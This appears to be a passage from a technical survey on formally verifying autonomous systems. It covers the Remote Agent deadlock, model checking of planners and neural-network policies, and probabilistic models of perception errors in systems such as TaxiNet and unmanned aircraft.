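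Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning, the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. Another part of the executive contained the same error, and two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of testing on the complete system had not revealed the problem, because it occurs only if an event arrives in the brief gap between a task's check and its sleep. The team found the cause that day, and later in the week Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

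A NASA group that did not know the cause then spent a weekend testing whether model checking could have found it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others wrote a small Java model of this code and ran it through Java PathFinder, at the time a translator from Java to Promela, and Spin found the deadlock. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise was not entirely blind.

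The 1997 study had not covered the faulty code because its purpose was to evaluate model checking rather than to approve Remote Agent for flight, and because the programmers wrote the faulty part after the study had ended. Extending the study would also have taken a lot of work. Building the 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks, whereas each search took at most 20 seconds and covered at most about 200,000 states.

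Havelund and colleagues made most of their simplifications informally and did not prove that these preserved the code's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, but the code may have contained others that the model did not. One simplification in the weekend exercise was to reset an event counter to zero after it reached two, since a counter that grows forever gives infinitely many states. They later built a tool that replaces such counters with predicates, such as whether a task's stored count equals the current one. This is the predicate abstraction described in the previous section, which produces an over-approximation.

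### Recent work on planners and domain models

Perseverance's planner has controlled the rover's daily schedule since October 2023. By December 2025 it had carried out more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days, according to Chien's 2026 talk *Trusted AI on Mars*. The evidence for its safety comes mainly from tests. Parjan and Gaines report that the test campaign covered 154 requirements, partly by replaying plans from the rover's earlier operations. They mention model checking among the methods the rover's software developers used, but the formal methods Chien lists for the planner are tools that analyse its code or monitor its memory use.

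The planner is simple enough that its developers could analyse some of it by hand. Because it never reconsiders an earlier placement, they could show that each part of the algorithm finishes within a limit set by the size of its input. Never reconsidering placements can also cause the kind of missed schedule described above. For this rover, a missed schedule usually means that less science gets done, while a planner that never finished could hold up other software.

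Other recent work uses software to write domain models. *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (2025) generates them from engineers' existing models of a production system, so that each action can be traced to its origin. Several other projects use language models to write or repair domain models, then test the results with example plans.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) starts from plans known to be valid. A validator runs each one on the generated domain model and reports either that some action's conditions do not hold or that the plan ends without reaching the goal. Such plans can reveal a domain model that is too strict, like the rover with too little power, but not one that is too permissive, like the rover that uplinks before drilling. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight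 Models* (2026) therefore adds plans that should fail. Each is labelled with the step at which it should fail, so the domain model must allow every step before that one and forbid the step itself.

*UniDomain* (2025) builds domain models for robots from recorded demonstrations and tests whether a planner can solve sample problems with them. This test favours permissive domain models, because an action with a missing condition makes problems easier to solve. A language model then judges whether the plan for the hardest sample problem is physically possible and sensible. A domain model with a missing condition can pass both tests if this one plan does not expose the error. A model checker could look for the error in every plan that the domain model permits, provided an engineer has stated the property that the faulty plans would violate.

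## Modelling a planner that is a neural network

A neural network can choose actions without searching for a plan. Its designers usually train it by reinforcement learning, adjusting the network to earn more reward as it tries out actions. The trained network is a policy. It takes the current state as a list of numbers and returns one number per action, and the robot performs the action with the highest number. Layers of neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

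A checker can run the network itself on a single state. Checking is harder when the model merges many concrete states into one abstract state, because the checker must then find every action the network could choose in any of those states. An engineer can read the conditions in a rule-based program and turn them into predicates, but a network has only weights.

### One decision and a whole run

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks of one decision from checks of whole runs. Their example of a single decision is a robot with a laser scanner and three actions: forward, left and right. The network's outputs for these are y₀, y₁ and y₂. Let X be the set of all sensor readings close to one in which an obstacle is directly ahead. The property is

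max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ for every input in X

which means that the robot never drives forward in this situation, even if its sensors are slightly off. A solver looks for an input in X that breaks the property. This problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but the engineer does not need a model of the environment.

Such a result does not show that the robot is safe. Suppose a network decides when to stop the robot from an earlier section, which drives toward a wall 10 m away in steps of 0.8 m. A solver proves that the network never outputs "drive" once the robot has travelled 9 m or more. If the network still outputs "drive" at 8.9 m, the robot gets its first stop command at 9.7 m. If it needs 1.5 m to brake, it hits the wall even though the proved property holds. The engineer could require the network to output "stop" from 7.7 m onward, but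 calculating this number requires a model of how the robot moves and brakes.

The single-decision check can also fail when the robot is safe. A network that would drive at 9.5 m breaks the property even if it always stops the robot before 8 m, so the robot never reaches 9.5 m. No check of one decision can show that a robot eventually reaches its charger, because the network might avoid each collision but keep turning left at one obstacle and right at the next forever.

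Checking single steps can support a conclusion about whole runs if the checks include the agent's motion. One method uses a barrier function B, which gives every state a number that is at most zero in the starting states and positive in the unsafe ones. If no step under the policy leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0, no run reaches an unsafe state. Finding B is hard. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that researchers often train a second network to serve as B. Training tests the condition only on sampled runs, so the researchers must then verify the second network too.

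### Collisions in a neural version of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The design uses a large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. Many papers on network verification analyse these networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most of this work checks individual decisions rather than whether the aircraft collide.

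Bak and Tran checked the closed loop. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a finite grid before passing it to the network, so that the network gives a single answer for each grid cell. They then worked backwards from collisions to check whether the system could reach any of them. Because rounding changes the system, a collision in the rounded version may not happen in the original. When the method failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also happen in the original system.

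The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each turn advisory instantly and flew ideal manoeuvres, and the intruder only flew straight. This makes the negative result stronger, because noise, slow reactions or an erratic intruder cannot have caused the collisions. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have shown much less. The result applies to networks made from an early prototype, so it does not show that the lookup table or later versions are unsafe.

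Most of the field's benchmarks still test single decisions. Marzari and colleagues compare tools on a single-decision ACAS Xu test and report that closed-loop checks have no standard benchmarks.

### Building the abstraction around the network

Marcel Vinzent and his colleagues at Saarland University apply predicate abstraction to policies in environments with finitely many states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), call their method policy predicate abstraction. Every variable is a whole number within fixed limits. Let T be the set of transitions (s, l, s′), where l is the action that leads from s to s′. The same action may have several possible results. If π(s) is the action that the network picks in s, the transitions that can actually occur are

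T^π = { (s, l, s′) ∈ T : π(s) = l }

T^π is far too large to list, so the tool groups states by which of a set of predicates they satisfy. For two groups A and A′, it checks whether any state in A has a transition in T^π to a state in A′, and if so, it adds a step from A to A′. It explores these steps from the groups that contain starting states. If it never reaches a group that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe, because the abstraction is an over-approximation.

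In an example from the paper, two variables x and y range from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. An action is possible when x ≥ y and reduces x by 1. To find out whether it can make the predicate false, the tool gives an SMT solver the constraints

x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y

The constraints have solutions, such as x = y = 1, so ordinary predicate abstraction adds the step. Policy predicate abstraction also adds the network to the constraints, with one equation per neuron. If the network has outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃, and n₂ belongs to this action, it also adds the constraints n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃. The original constraints hold only in the five states where x and y are equal and at least 1, so the step exists only if the network picks the action in at least one of those states.

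Each question contains one copy of the network, however long the runs are. Bounded model checking instead looks for a complete run of L steps that ends in an unsafe state. The network makes a new decision at every step, so the solver needs L copies. For every ReLU neuron, the solver must consider two cases, depending on whether the neuron's input is positive. A network with two layers of 64 such neurons has 128 of these case splits, and ten copies have 1,280. In the 2022 experiments, with a limit of 12 hours per task, bounded model checking got no further than seven steps on any task except a small car-racing one, and no further than four with the largest networks.

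Even one copy takes a lot of computation for a general-purpose solver. The tool first lets the variables take fractional values, so that it can use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If there is no fractional solution, there is no whole-number solution either, and the tool can leave the step out. If Marabou returns a solution such as x = 2.5, the tool runs Marabou again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out. Without such shortcuts, the method almost never finished.

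### Why the number of predicates matters

In 2022 Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand and varied their number. The tool was usually fastest with a medium number.

With few predicates, each abstract state covers a large region of network inputs. Many neurons are positive in one part of the region and not in another, so the solver has to check many combinations. Adding predicates makes the regions smaller, so more of the neurons are positive either everywhere in a region or nowhere in it. Extra predicates also remove steps that the policy would never take, which leaves fewer abstract states to explore. But each new predicate can double the number of abstract states, and eventually this growth adds more work than the extra predicates save. In the tasks with stacks of blocks, the best set of predicates captured everything except the costs of moves, which had little to do with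 safety.

With many predicates, checking the environment together with the network was sometimes faster than checking the environment alone. The network makes each query harder to answer, but it also rules out most actions, so the tool has far fewer abstract states to visit.

### Counterexamples that only the network rules out

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) uses counterexample-guided refinement to find predicates automatically. In ordinary refinement, a counterexample is spurious because it is impossible in the environment. When the planner is a neural policy, a counterexample can also be spurious because the network would never select all of its steps, even if each one is possible in the environment.

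A simplified version of one of their benchmarks shows how this happens. A truck carrying two, three or four packages starts in front of a bridge that can hold only one. The network drops a package at each of these loads. It would wrongly drive on with five or more, but the truck never carries that many. Suppose the abstraction records only where the truck is and whether it has more than one package. Every overload in front of the bridge then falls into the same abstract state. Since the network would drive with five packages, the abstraction contains a step from this state onto the bridge, and the checker reports an accident.

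The tool handles such a report in four steps.

1. It ignores the network and asks a solver whether the same actions could lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. If not, it refines the abstraction in the ordinary way.
2. If they could, the solver returns one concrete run. Here the truck drives onto the bridge with two packages, which nothing in the world prevents.
3. The tool runs the network on each state of this run. If the network picks the required action every time, the policy is unsafe.
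4. If the network picks a different action somewhere, the tool adds predicates that split the abstract state at that point, and builds the abstraction again. In the example, the network picks "drop" where the run requires "drive".

The tool can choose the new predicates in two ways. The first, concretization exclusion, separates the state where the network disagreed from all others. For the truck with two packages, it adds the predicates load ≤ 1 and load ≥ 3, and similar ones for the location. Trucks with three or four packages still share an abstract state with those carrying five, so the tool needs one or two more rounds.

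Witness splitting also uses a witness, a state in which the network does pick the required action. If the witness is a truck with five packages, the tool adds the single predicate load < 5, which separates all three starting loads from the faulty decisions. A witness with nine packages would instead give load < 9, which leaves the loads from five to eight on the wrong side. Both methods only approximate the boundary between the network's decisions, since each predicate compares one variable with a constant.

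Because the tool tests only one concrete run per round, it never needs several copies of the network in one query. It may dismiss a counterexample that a different concrete run would have confirmed, but the remaining runs stay in the abstraction and a later round can find them. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with a correct answer, because each round separates at least two states that were previously grouped together and the number of states is finite, but their proof gives no practical limit on the number of rounds.

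### Policies proved safe and unsafe

The 2023 experiments used stacks of blocks, an eight-tile sliding puzzle, and the truck. A state was unsafe if too many blocks lay on the table, if a tile was in a forbidden position, or if the truck was overloaded on the bridge. An attempt to move a block or tile could fail, and each failure raised the cost of moving it. Some networks took these costs into account and others did not. Every network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The table gives the results with witness splitting, within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

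| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 1 h 39 min |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8 h 6 min | No answer | No answer |
| Puzzle | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11 h 4 min | Safe, 11 h 45 min |
| 4 blocks, with costs | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 6 h 58 min |
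| 6 blocks, with costs | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | No answer |
| 8 blocks, with costs | Unsafe, 3 min | No answer | No answer |
| Puzzle, with costs | Unsafe, 2 h 14 min | No answer | No answer |
| Truck | Unsafe, 1 s | Unsafe, 64 s | Unsafe, 1 s |

Witness splitting settled 20 of the 27 cases and concretization exclusion settled 17, though the latter was often faster on the easier cases. The tool usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates, but the two successful proofs for the puzzle needed 123 and 128.

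Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and tried six of its methods. Five of these can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. The methods were better at finding errors. On the three unsafe policies for blocks and puzzles, the fastest nuXmv method took 8 seconds, 17 seconds and 14 minutes, much faster than witness splitting. All the errors in the table were between one and four steps from a starting state, which suits bounded checking. The comparison shows that general-purpose methods work poorly on networks, but it does not include another tool built for the same job.

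A policy marked "safe" in the table has not been shown to finish its task. The network may pick an action that is impossible in the current state, such as lifting a block from under another. The model then has no next step and the run ends. A policy that got stuck immediately would therefore count as safe, much like the planning models in the previous section that passed because nothing could happen. Vinzent and colleagues report that their policies mostly pick possible actions, so the safety proofs probably don't hold merely because the policies get stuck.

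### When failed actions have probabilities

In these experiments the checker treated a failed move as a nondeterministic choice, so a policy was unsafe if any sequence of failures led to an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) includes the probabilities of these failures. It defines a policy as safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most a given limit, for every starting state and every outcome of any remaining nondeterministic choices.

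When the requirement limits the probability of an unsafe run, a counterexample has to be a set of runs whose probabilities together exceed the limit, because one unlikely run does not show that the probability is too high. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the abstraction contains two unsafe runs with probability 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. The counterexample can be spurious even if both runs are real, because one may be possible only from one starting state and the other only from another. The probability of an unsafe run is then no more than 0.3 from any single starting state. The network alone can cause this by acting differently in two starting states from which the world would allow both runs. The tool responds by adding predicates that separate the starting states.

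The tool narrows down the worst-case probability by repeating the check with different limits. In one task, four blocks could fall onto the table at random. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, the tool took 18 seconds to establish that the probability of too many blocks on the table was between 0.37 and 0.41. For a network with 64 neurons per layer, it took just over two hours to establish that the probability was between 0.17 and 0.19.

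The tool finished on 16 of 32 cases. In ten of these, it found a worst-case probability of at least 0.95, which showed that the policy was bad. For the truck, 12 hours of computing showed only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1. Established probabilistic model checkers, given a translation of the network, failed on every case but one, which took Storm 180 seconds, more than twice as long as the new tool.

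### Policies that choose at random

Some policies do not always pick the action with the highest output. They turn the outputs z₁, …, z_k into probabilities and choose at random. The usual formula is

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_k))

Choosing actions with some randomness can help a robot that cannot fully observe its surroundings or that faces an opponent. But the network may then give an action a different probability in each of the concrete states that the checker groups into one abstract state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore labels each abstract step with a range of probabilities, which produces an interval Markov decision process.

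Suppose a network controlling a car accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in some region of states, and accelerating there causes a crash. The checker uses the worst value, 0.3. Using the worst value at every step gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps.

To find the range for a region, the tool computes the lowest and highest value of each network output there. An action is most likely when its output is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible. The paper's formula uses one minus the lowest value for the other outputs, which does not always give a valid upper limit and is probably a misprint. If the range is too wide, the tool samples 1,000 states from the region, looks for a line that separates high probabilities from low ones, and splits the region along it.

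Unlike the policies in the previous experiments, these policies control continuous motion. In one benchmark, a car controlled by a network with two 64-neuron layers follows another car and must not hit it within seven steps. For this same network, the upper limit on the probability of a collision ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on how finely the tool divided the states and on the shape of the regions. All of these limits are valid, so the true probability is at most 0.031, and the rest of the 0.62 came from the coarseness of the model. The finest division took two and a half hours, and the coarsest took 29 minutes.

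The tool could handle at most about seven steps for the car in three hours. It reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball and six for a pendulum balanced upright. A limit that covers only six steps gives little assurance about a machine that has to run all day.

### Running the network on every state it reaches

If the environment has few enough states, the network can simply be run in each state the model reaches, without analysing how it works internally. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) builds the model this way. It runs the network in the initial state, adds only the actions to which the network gives a probability above zero, and repeats this in each new state. In the paper's example, the network moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state 2 with probability 0.2, so the model gets a transition to state 2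 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The finished model is an ordinary Markov chain, which is passed to Storm.

The number of states limits what can be checked, while the size of the network affects only how long each run of the network takes. One network had two layers of 1,024 neurons, far more than in the experiments described above.

| Task | States | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chicken crosses a busy road | 496 | 11 s | Crosses safely with probability 0.7 |
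| A robot avoids two moving obstacles | 15,625 | 22 min | Collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84 |
| A climber avoids falling objects | 40,960 | 22 min | Is eventually hit with probability 1 |

An earlier version of the method kept only the network's most likely action in each state. For the climber, this gave a probability of being hit of 0 instead of 1. The climber is never hit under the simplified policy, but the real policy sometimes picks a less likely action, and over an unlimited climb even a small risk at each step can add up to certainty. An engineer who replaces a random policy with its most likely actions is therefore checking a different policy.

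Building only the reachable states did not make the model smaller in these tasks. It had as many states as the environment without any policy, presumably because the networks gave almost every action some small probability. Policies that always pick one action in a given state leave out many more states. Even so, when Vinzent and colleagues tried listing every reachable state in 2022, they verified the car-racing task in under a second but ran out of memory on all the others. Abstraction is worth the extra work in such tasks, where the network is small but the number of states is huge.

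### Which networks are within reach

The closed-loop proofs above cover networks with at most 128 hidden neurons, unless the environment has few enough states to list. Manganaris and colleagues find a similar limit across the wider field, where many tools accept only feedforward networks (which pass information in one direction and keep no memory) with ReLU neurons and a small or moderate number of layers.

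For vehicles in continuous motion, most methods compute the region that the vehicle can reach, one step at a time. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a simple shape, compute where those outputs could take the vehicle, and enclose the result again. Each enclosure adds some states that the vehicle cannot reach, and the next step carries these along, so the region soon becomes too large to prove anything. Newer tools reduce this error by approximating the network with a polynomial. Verisig uses a different method for networks of sigmoid neurons. Because the sigmoid function satisfies a simple differential equation, the tool can turn the whole network into a hybrid automaton and combine it with a model of the vehicle. According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers have mostly demonstrated methods of this type on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

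Recurrent networks are harder to check because they carry a memory from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. A checker has to consider every memory that some history could have produced. Marzari and colleagues explain that the available abstractions also include memories that no history could produce, which causes spurious counterexamples. A modeller can turn the memory into a finite set of states, but their number grows exponentially with the size of the memory.

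Advanced robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which these tools largely cannot handle. A transformer's calculations do not divide into simple cases as those of a ReLU neuron do, and its decision can depend on a history of any length. Marzari and colleagues' overview includes one method for transformers, but it covers only single decisions, and they do not consider it ready for trained policies. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilities over short periods, to handle larger networks.

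An engineer who needs a proof for such a robot today can verify a small program that overrides unsafe actions, as the safety agent does on the inspection robot, instead of analysing the network. The checker treats the network as a nondeterministic choice among all actions, so the proof holds for a network of any size, but it doesn't show whether the robot will get its work done.

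## Modelling sensor errors, people and chance

A model checker can treat a neural-network planner as a free choice among all its outputs, because a small program can override the planner's bad choices. This works less well for a network that processes camera images, because if it can output anything, it may never report an obstacle to the overriding program, and the checker can then prove very little. People and hardware faults raise the same difficulty, since nobody can write exact rules for what a pedestrian will do or when a motor will fail.

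Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5% of frames. The robot has three frames in which to notice the obstacle and hits it if the detector misses all three. A modeller can represent the detector in three ways.

| Each frame in the model | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic choice between detection and miss | A collision is possible | Worst case: at least one sequence of choices ends in a collision |
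| Miss with probability 0.05 | 0.05³ = 0.000125 | Expected frequency: one collision per 8,000 obstacles |
| Miss with a probability between 0.037 and 0.065 | 0.00005 to 0.00027 | Bounds on the expected frequency |

The range in the last row is the 95% confidence interval for a detector that missed 50 of 1,000 test frames. The second and third rows also assume that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, but it often does.

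A proof that uses nondeterministic choice holds for any error rate and needs no data, but often no such proof exists, because the model also allows a sensor that never works. A Markov decision process combines nondeterministic choice with probabilities by assigning probabilities to some events and leaving others nondeterministic. The checker then computes the lowest and highest probability that a property holds, over all ways of resolving the nondeterministic choices.

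### An unmanned aircraft with and without probabilities

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, modelled one aircraft first without probabilities and then with them. They took three requirements from the British Rules of the Air:

- If another aircraft approaches head-on, turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
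- Do not taxi without permission from air traffic control.

In the first version, written for Spin, the sensor unit can report approaching aircraft and the navigation unit can request course changes at any moment, and air traffic control may grant or refuse permission. Spin showed that the control program obeys all three rules whatever the other components do. This model treats an aircraft as approaching exactly when the sensor unit reports one, so the sensor cannot miss an aircraft.

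Webster and colleagues then rebuilt the model in PRISM with a sensor that is 95% accurate. When an aircraft approaches, the program switches to its avoidance state with probability 0.95 and otherwise continues in normal flight. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that the program is in the avoidance state whenever an aircraft is approaching.

This is lower than 0.95 because the formula covers a whole run, and a single miss violates it. The formula holds with probability 0.95 in a run with one approaching aircraft, 0.90 with two, and 0.86 with three. The result therefore depends on how much traffic the aircraft meets. The Spin model left this open, but PRISM can return a single probability only if the model leaves nothing open, so the second model must also contain probabilities for the traffic, which the paper does not state. If the number of encounters were left open and unlimited, the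 lowest probability would be zero.

The refinement shows how quickly a small sensor error accumulates, but it needs an assumption about traffic that the first proof did not. It does not estimate collisions, because the formula fails at the first miss, even if the sensor would have detected the aircraft a second later. Webster and colleagues suggest that such figures could support certification, where a single fault with catastrophic results may occur at most once in a billion flying hours. The model would first need realistic traffic and a way to convert its steps into hours.

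The 95% was only an illustration. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) takes the probabilities for its unmanned aircraft from small simulations of individual actions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) follows the same two stages as Webster and colleagues, first checking a robot's logic exhaustively and then modelling collisions, radiation and battery use in PRISM. It keeps quantities such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone as parameters that engineers can vary.

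### From test images to transition probabilities

For a camera, the probabilities can come from labelled test images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction.

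The researchers built the model as follows.

1. They divided the distances into five classes and the headings into three: left, straight and right.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 images whose true classes they knew, and counted how often it assigned images of each true class to each estimated class. The resulting table is a confusion matrix.
3. They divided each count by the total for its true class. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, the network classified 2,139 as left, which gives a probability of 2,139 / 7,035 = 0.304.
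4. They used these fractions as the probabilities of moving from a true position to an estimated one.
5. They added the controller, which turns the estimate into a command, and the aircraft's motion, which turns the command and the true position into the next true position.

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
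| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

Let α(s, y) be the probability that the network estimates y when the true position is s, g(y) the controller's command, and f(s, g(y)) the next position. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y) over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, and the network gets the distance right. With probability 0.304 it estimates a left heading, so the controller needlessly turns the aircraft to the right. The next estimate comes from the row for a right heading, and about half the time it is correct and the controller corrects the heading. The network gets the heading wrong in 30% of all images, but a single mistake rarely takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

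The model contains neither the camera nor the network's neurons, so the size of the network doesn't affect the size of the model. PRISM answered a query covering 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. The study doesn't give the number of states, but a companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), reports 261 states for the controller and the motion with five distance classes, and 92,709 with 101 classes.

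The taxiing study shows its computed probabilities only in charts. A hand calculation from its published code gives about a 0.9% chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within four steps and about a 1.7% chance that it turns too far. The researchers also used a tool, FACT, that takes the counts instead of the fractions and computes a confidence interval for the final result. For four steps, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals reach up to roughly 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. FACT could not analyse more than four steps within two hours. Short runs are still useful because the system steers only between waypoints that another component sets.

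The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so this error has a zero in the table and the model gives it a probability of zero. In the controller that Păsăreanu and colleagues print in the companion paper, this error on the centre line would turn the aircraft further left, straight past the heading limit. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.14% (at 95% confidence). The confidence intervals do not cover this possibility, because the researchers left out every transition they had not observed.

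### Perception that may be wrong in any way

Păsăreanu and colleagues also checked the taxiing system without probabilities. The checker found no errors when they assumed perfect perception. If the network may output any estimate, the aircraft can leave the taxiway, so they used a tool to compute which sequences of estimates keep it safe.

Some wrong estimates are harmless. In the version with three distance classes, suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. The correct estimate is safe, and so are "right of the line, pointing straight" and "on the line, pointing right", because all three make the controller turn left. Such requirements are more useful for testing than accuracy, which counts harmless and dangerous mistakes alike.

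The tool can also express the safe sequences in terms of estimates alone, so that a monitor can enforce them without knowing the aircraft's true position. This guarantees safety in the model but makes the monitor strict. When Păsăreanu and colleagues added the measured error rates, the probability that the network would violate the monitor's conditions approached 1 as the run got longer, even for the more accurate of two networks. The monitor would therefore almost certainly interrupt a long enough run.

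### Errors that persist

The taxiing model draws a new estimate at every step. Given the aircraft's true position, an error at one step does not make an error at the next more likely. But real errors often have causes that last, such as glare, dirt on the lens or a dark obstacle on a dark road.

The probability of 0.000125 in the opening example holds only if errors are independent. If errors always persist, the detector never detects 5% of obstacles and always detects the rest, so the probability is 0.05, which is 400 times as high. A detector with independent errors and one with persistent errors both miss obstacles in 5% of frames, so a confusion matrix cannot distinguish them.

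A better model records whether the detector missed the previous frame. If r is the probability that a miss follows a miss, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05 × r².

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of three misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 0.000125 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 |
| 1 (always persists) | 0.05 |

To keep the overall rate at 5%, the probability of a miss after a detection must be 0.05 × (1 − r) / 0.95, or about 0.01 when r is 0.8. The extra memory can double the number of states, and estimating r requires recordings of consecutive frames rather than separate images. An engineer without such recordings can use 0.05 as an upper limit on the probability of three misses in a row, because they cannot be more likely than the first miss alone.

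A range for the miss rate does not solve this problem, since even the upper end of the range in the opening example gives only 0.00027. The range accounts for having too few test frames, not for errors that occur together. It may also be too narrow, since 1,000 frames from a few videos contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

The assumption that errors are independent matters even more over longer sequences. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking software loses a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With a 5% miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ if the misses are independent, but again 0.05 if errors persist. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection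 rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. *The missing link* (2021) argues that the formula linking single-frame errors to dangerous sequences has to depend on the driving conditions.

The assumption also affects a safeguard in the taxiing study. A check on the network's neurons rejects images that the network is likely to get wrong. The system then takes another image, and after a set number of rejections in a row it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The check rejected 17.9% of the test images. If images were independent, the probability of three rejections in a row would be only 0.6%, but in poor light the check might reject every image.

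### Separate models for bright and dark conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split TaxiNet's test images by lighting. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead in the dark, the network output a left heading 621 times and the correct position 499 times.

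They built a confusion matrix for each condition and computed the probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps. They assumed the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight, and the table gives the highest probability of an error under that assumption.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
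| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model works as if the lighting changed at random at every step. Its result is ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and far too low for one in the dark. Splitting the data by lighting condition removes one cause of persistent errors, but the model still treats errors within each condition as independent.

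Nobody knows in advance when the light will change, so Watson and colleagues leave the order of conditions open. Suppose the probability of an error in one period is at most ε under either condition, for every start in some permitted set, and an aircraft that avoids an error always ends the period within that set. Then the probability of an error in k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

whatever the order. If ε is 0.03, for example, ten periods have a limit of 26%. The lighting is a nondeterministic choice here, while the network's mistakes keep their probabilities.

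### Ranges learned from limited data

An engineer can also put a confidence interval on each transition, which gives an interval Markov decision process like the one used earlier for random policies. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that intervals based only on the amount of data can be too narrow. For example, a detector may work much better at 20 m than at 30 m. If one cell of the model covers that whole range, an average over the cell is too optimistic for a car at the far end. They therefore estimate how much detection varies within each cell and widen the intervals to match. In tests of an emergency braking system, including some with a real object detector in a driving simulator, their method gave conservative safety estimates, while simpler methods did not.

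In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) state the result as one probability inside another: with confidence 1 − α, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. α is the chance that the test data were misleading enough for the true error rates to fall outside the intervals, and β is the highest probability of an unsafe run if they fall inside. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, simply calling the system 99% safe would be wrong, because that ignores the 5% chance that the true error rates are outside the intervals.

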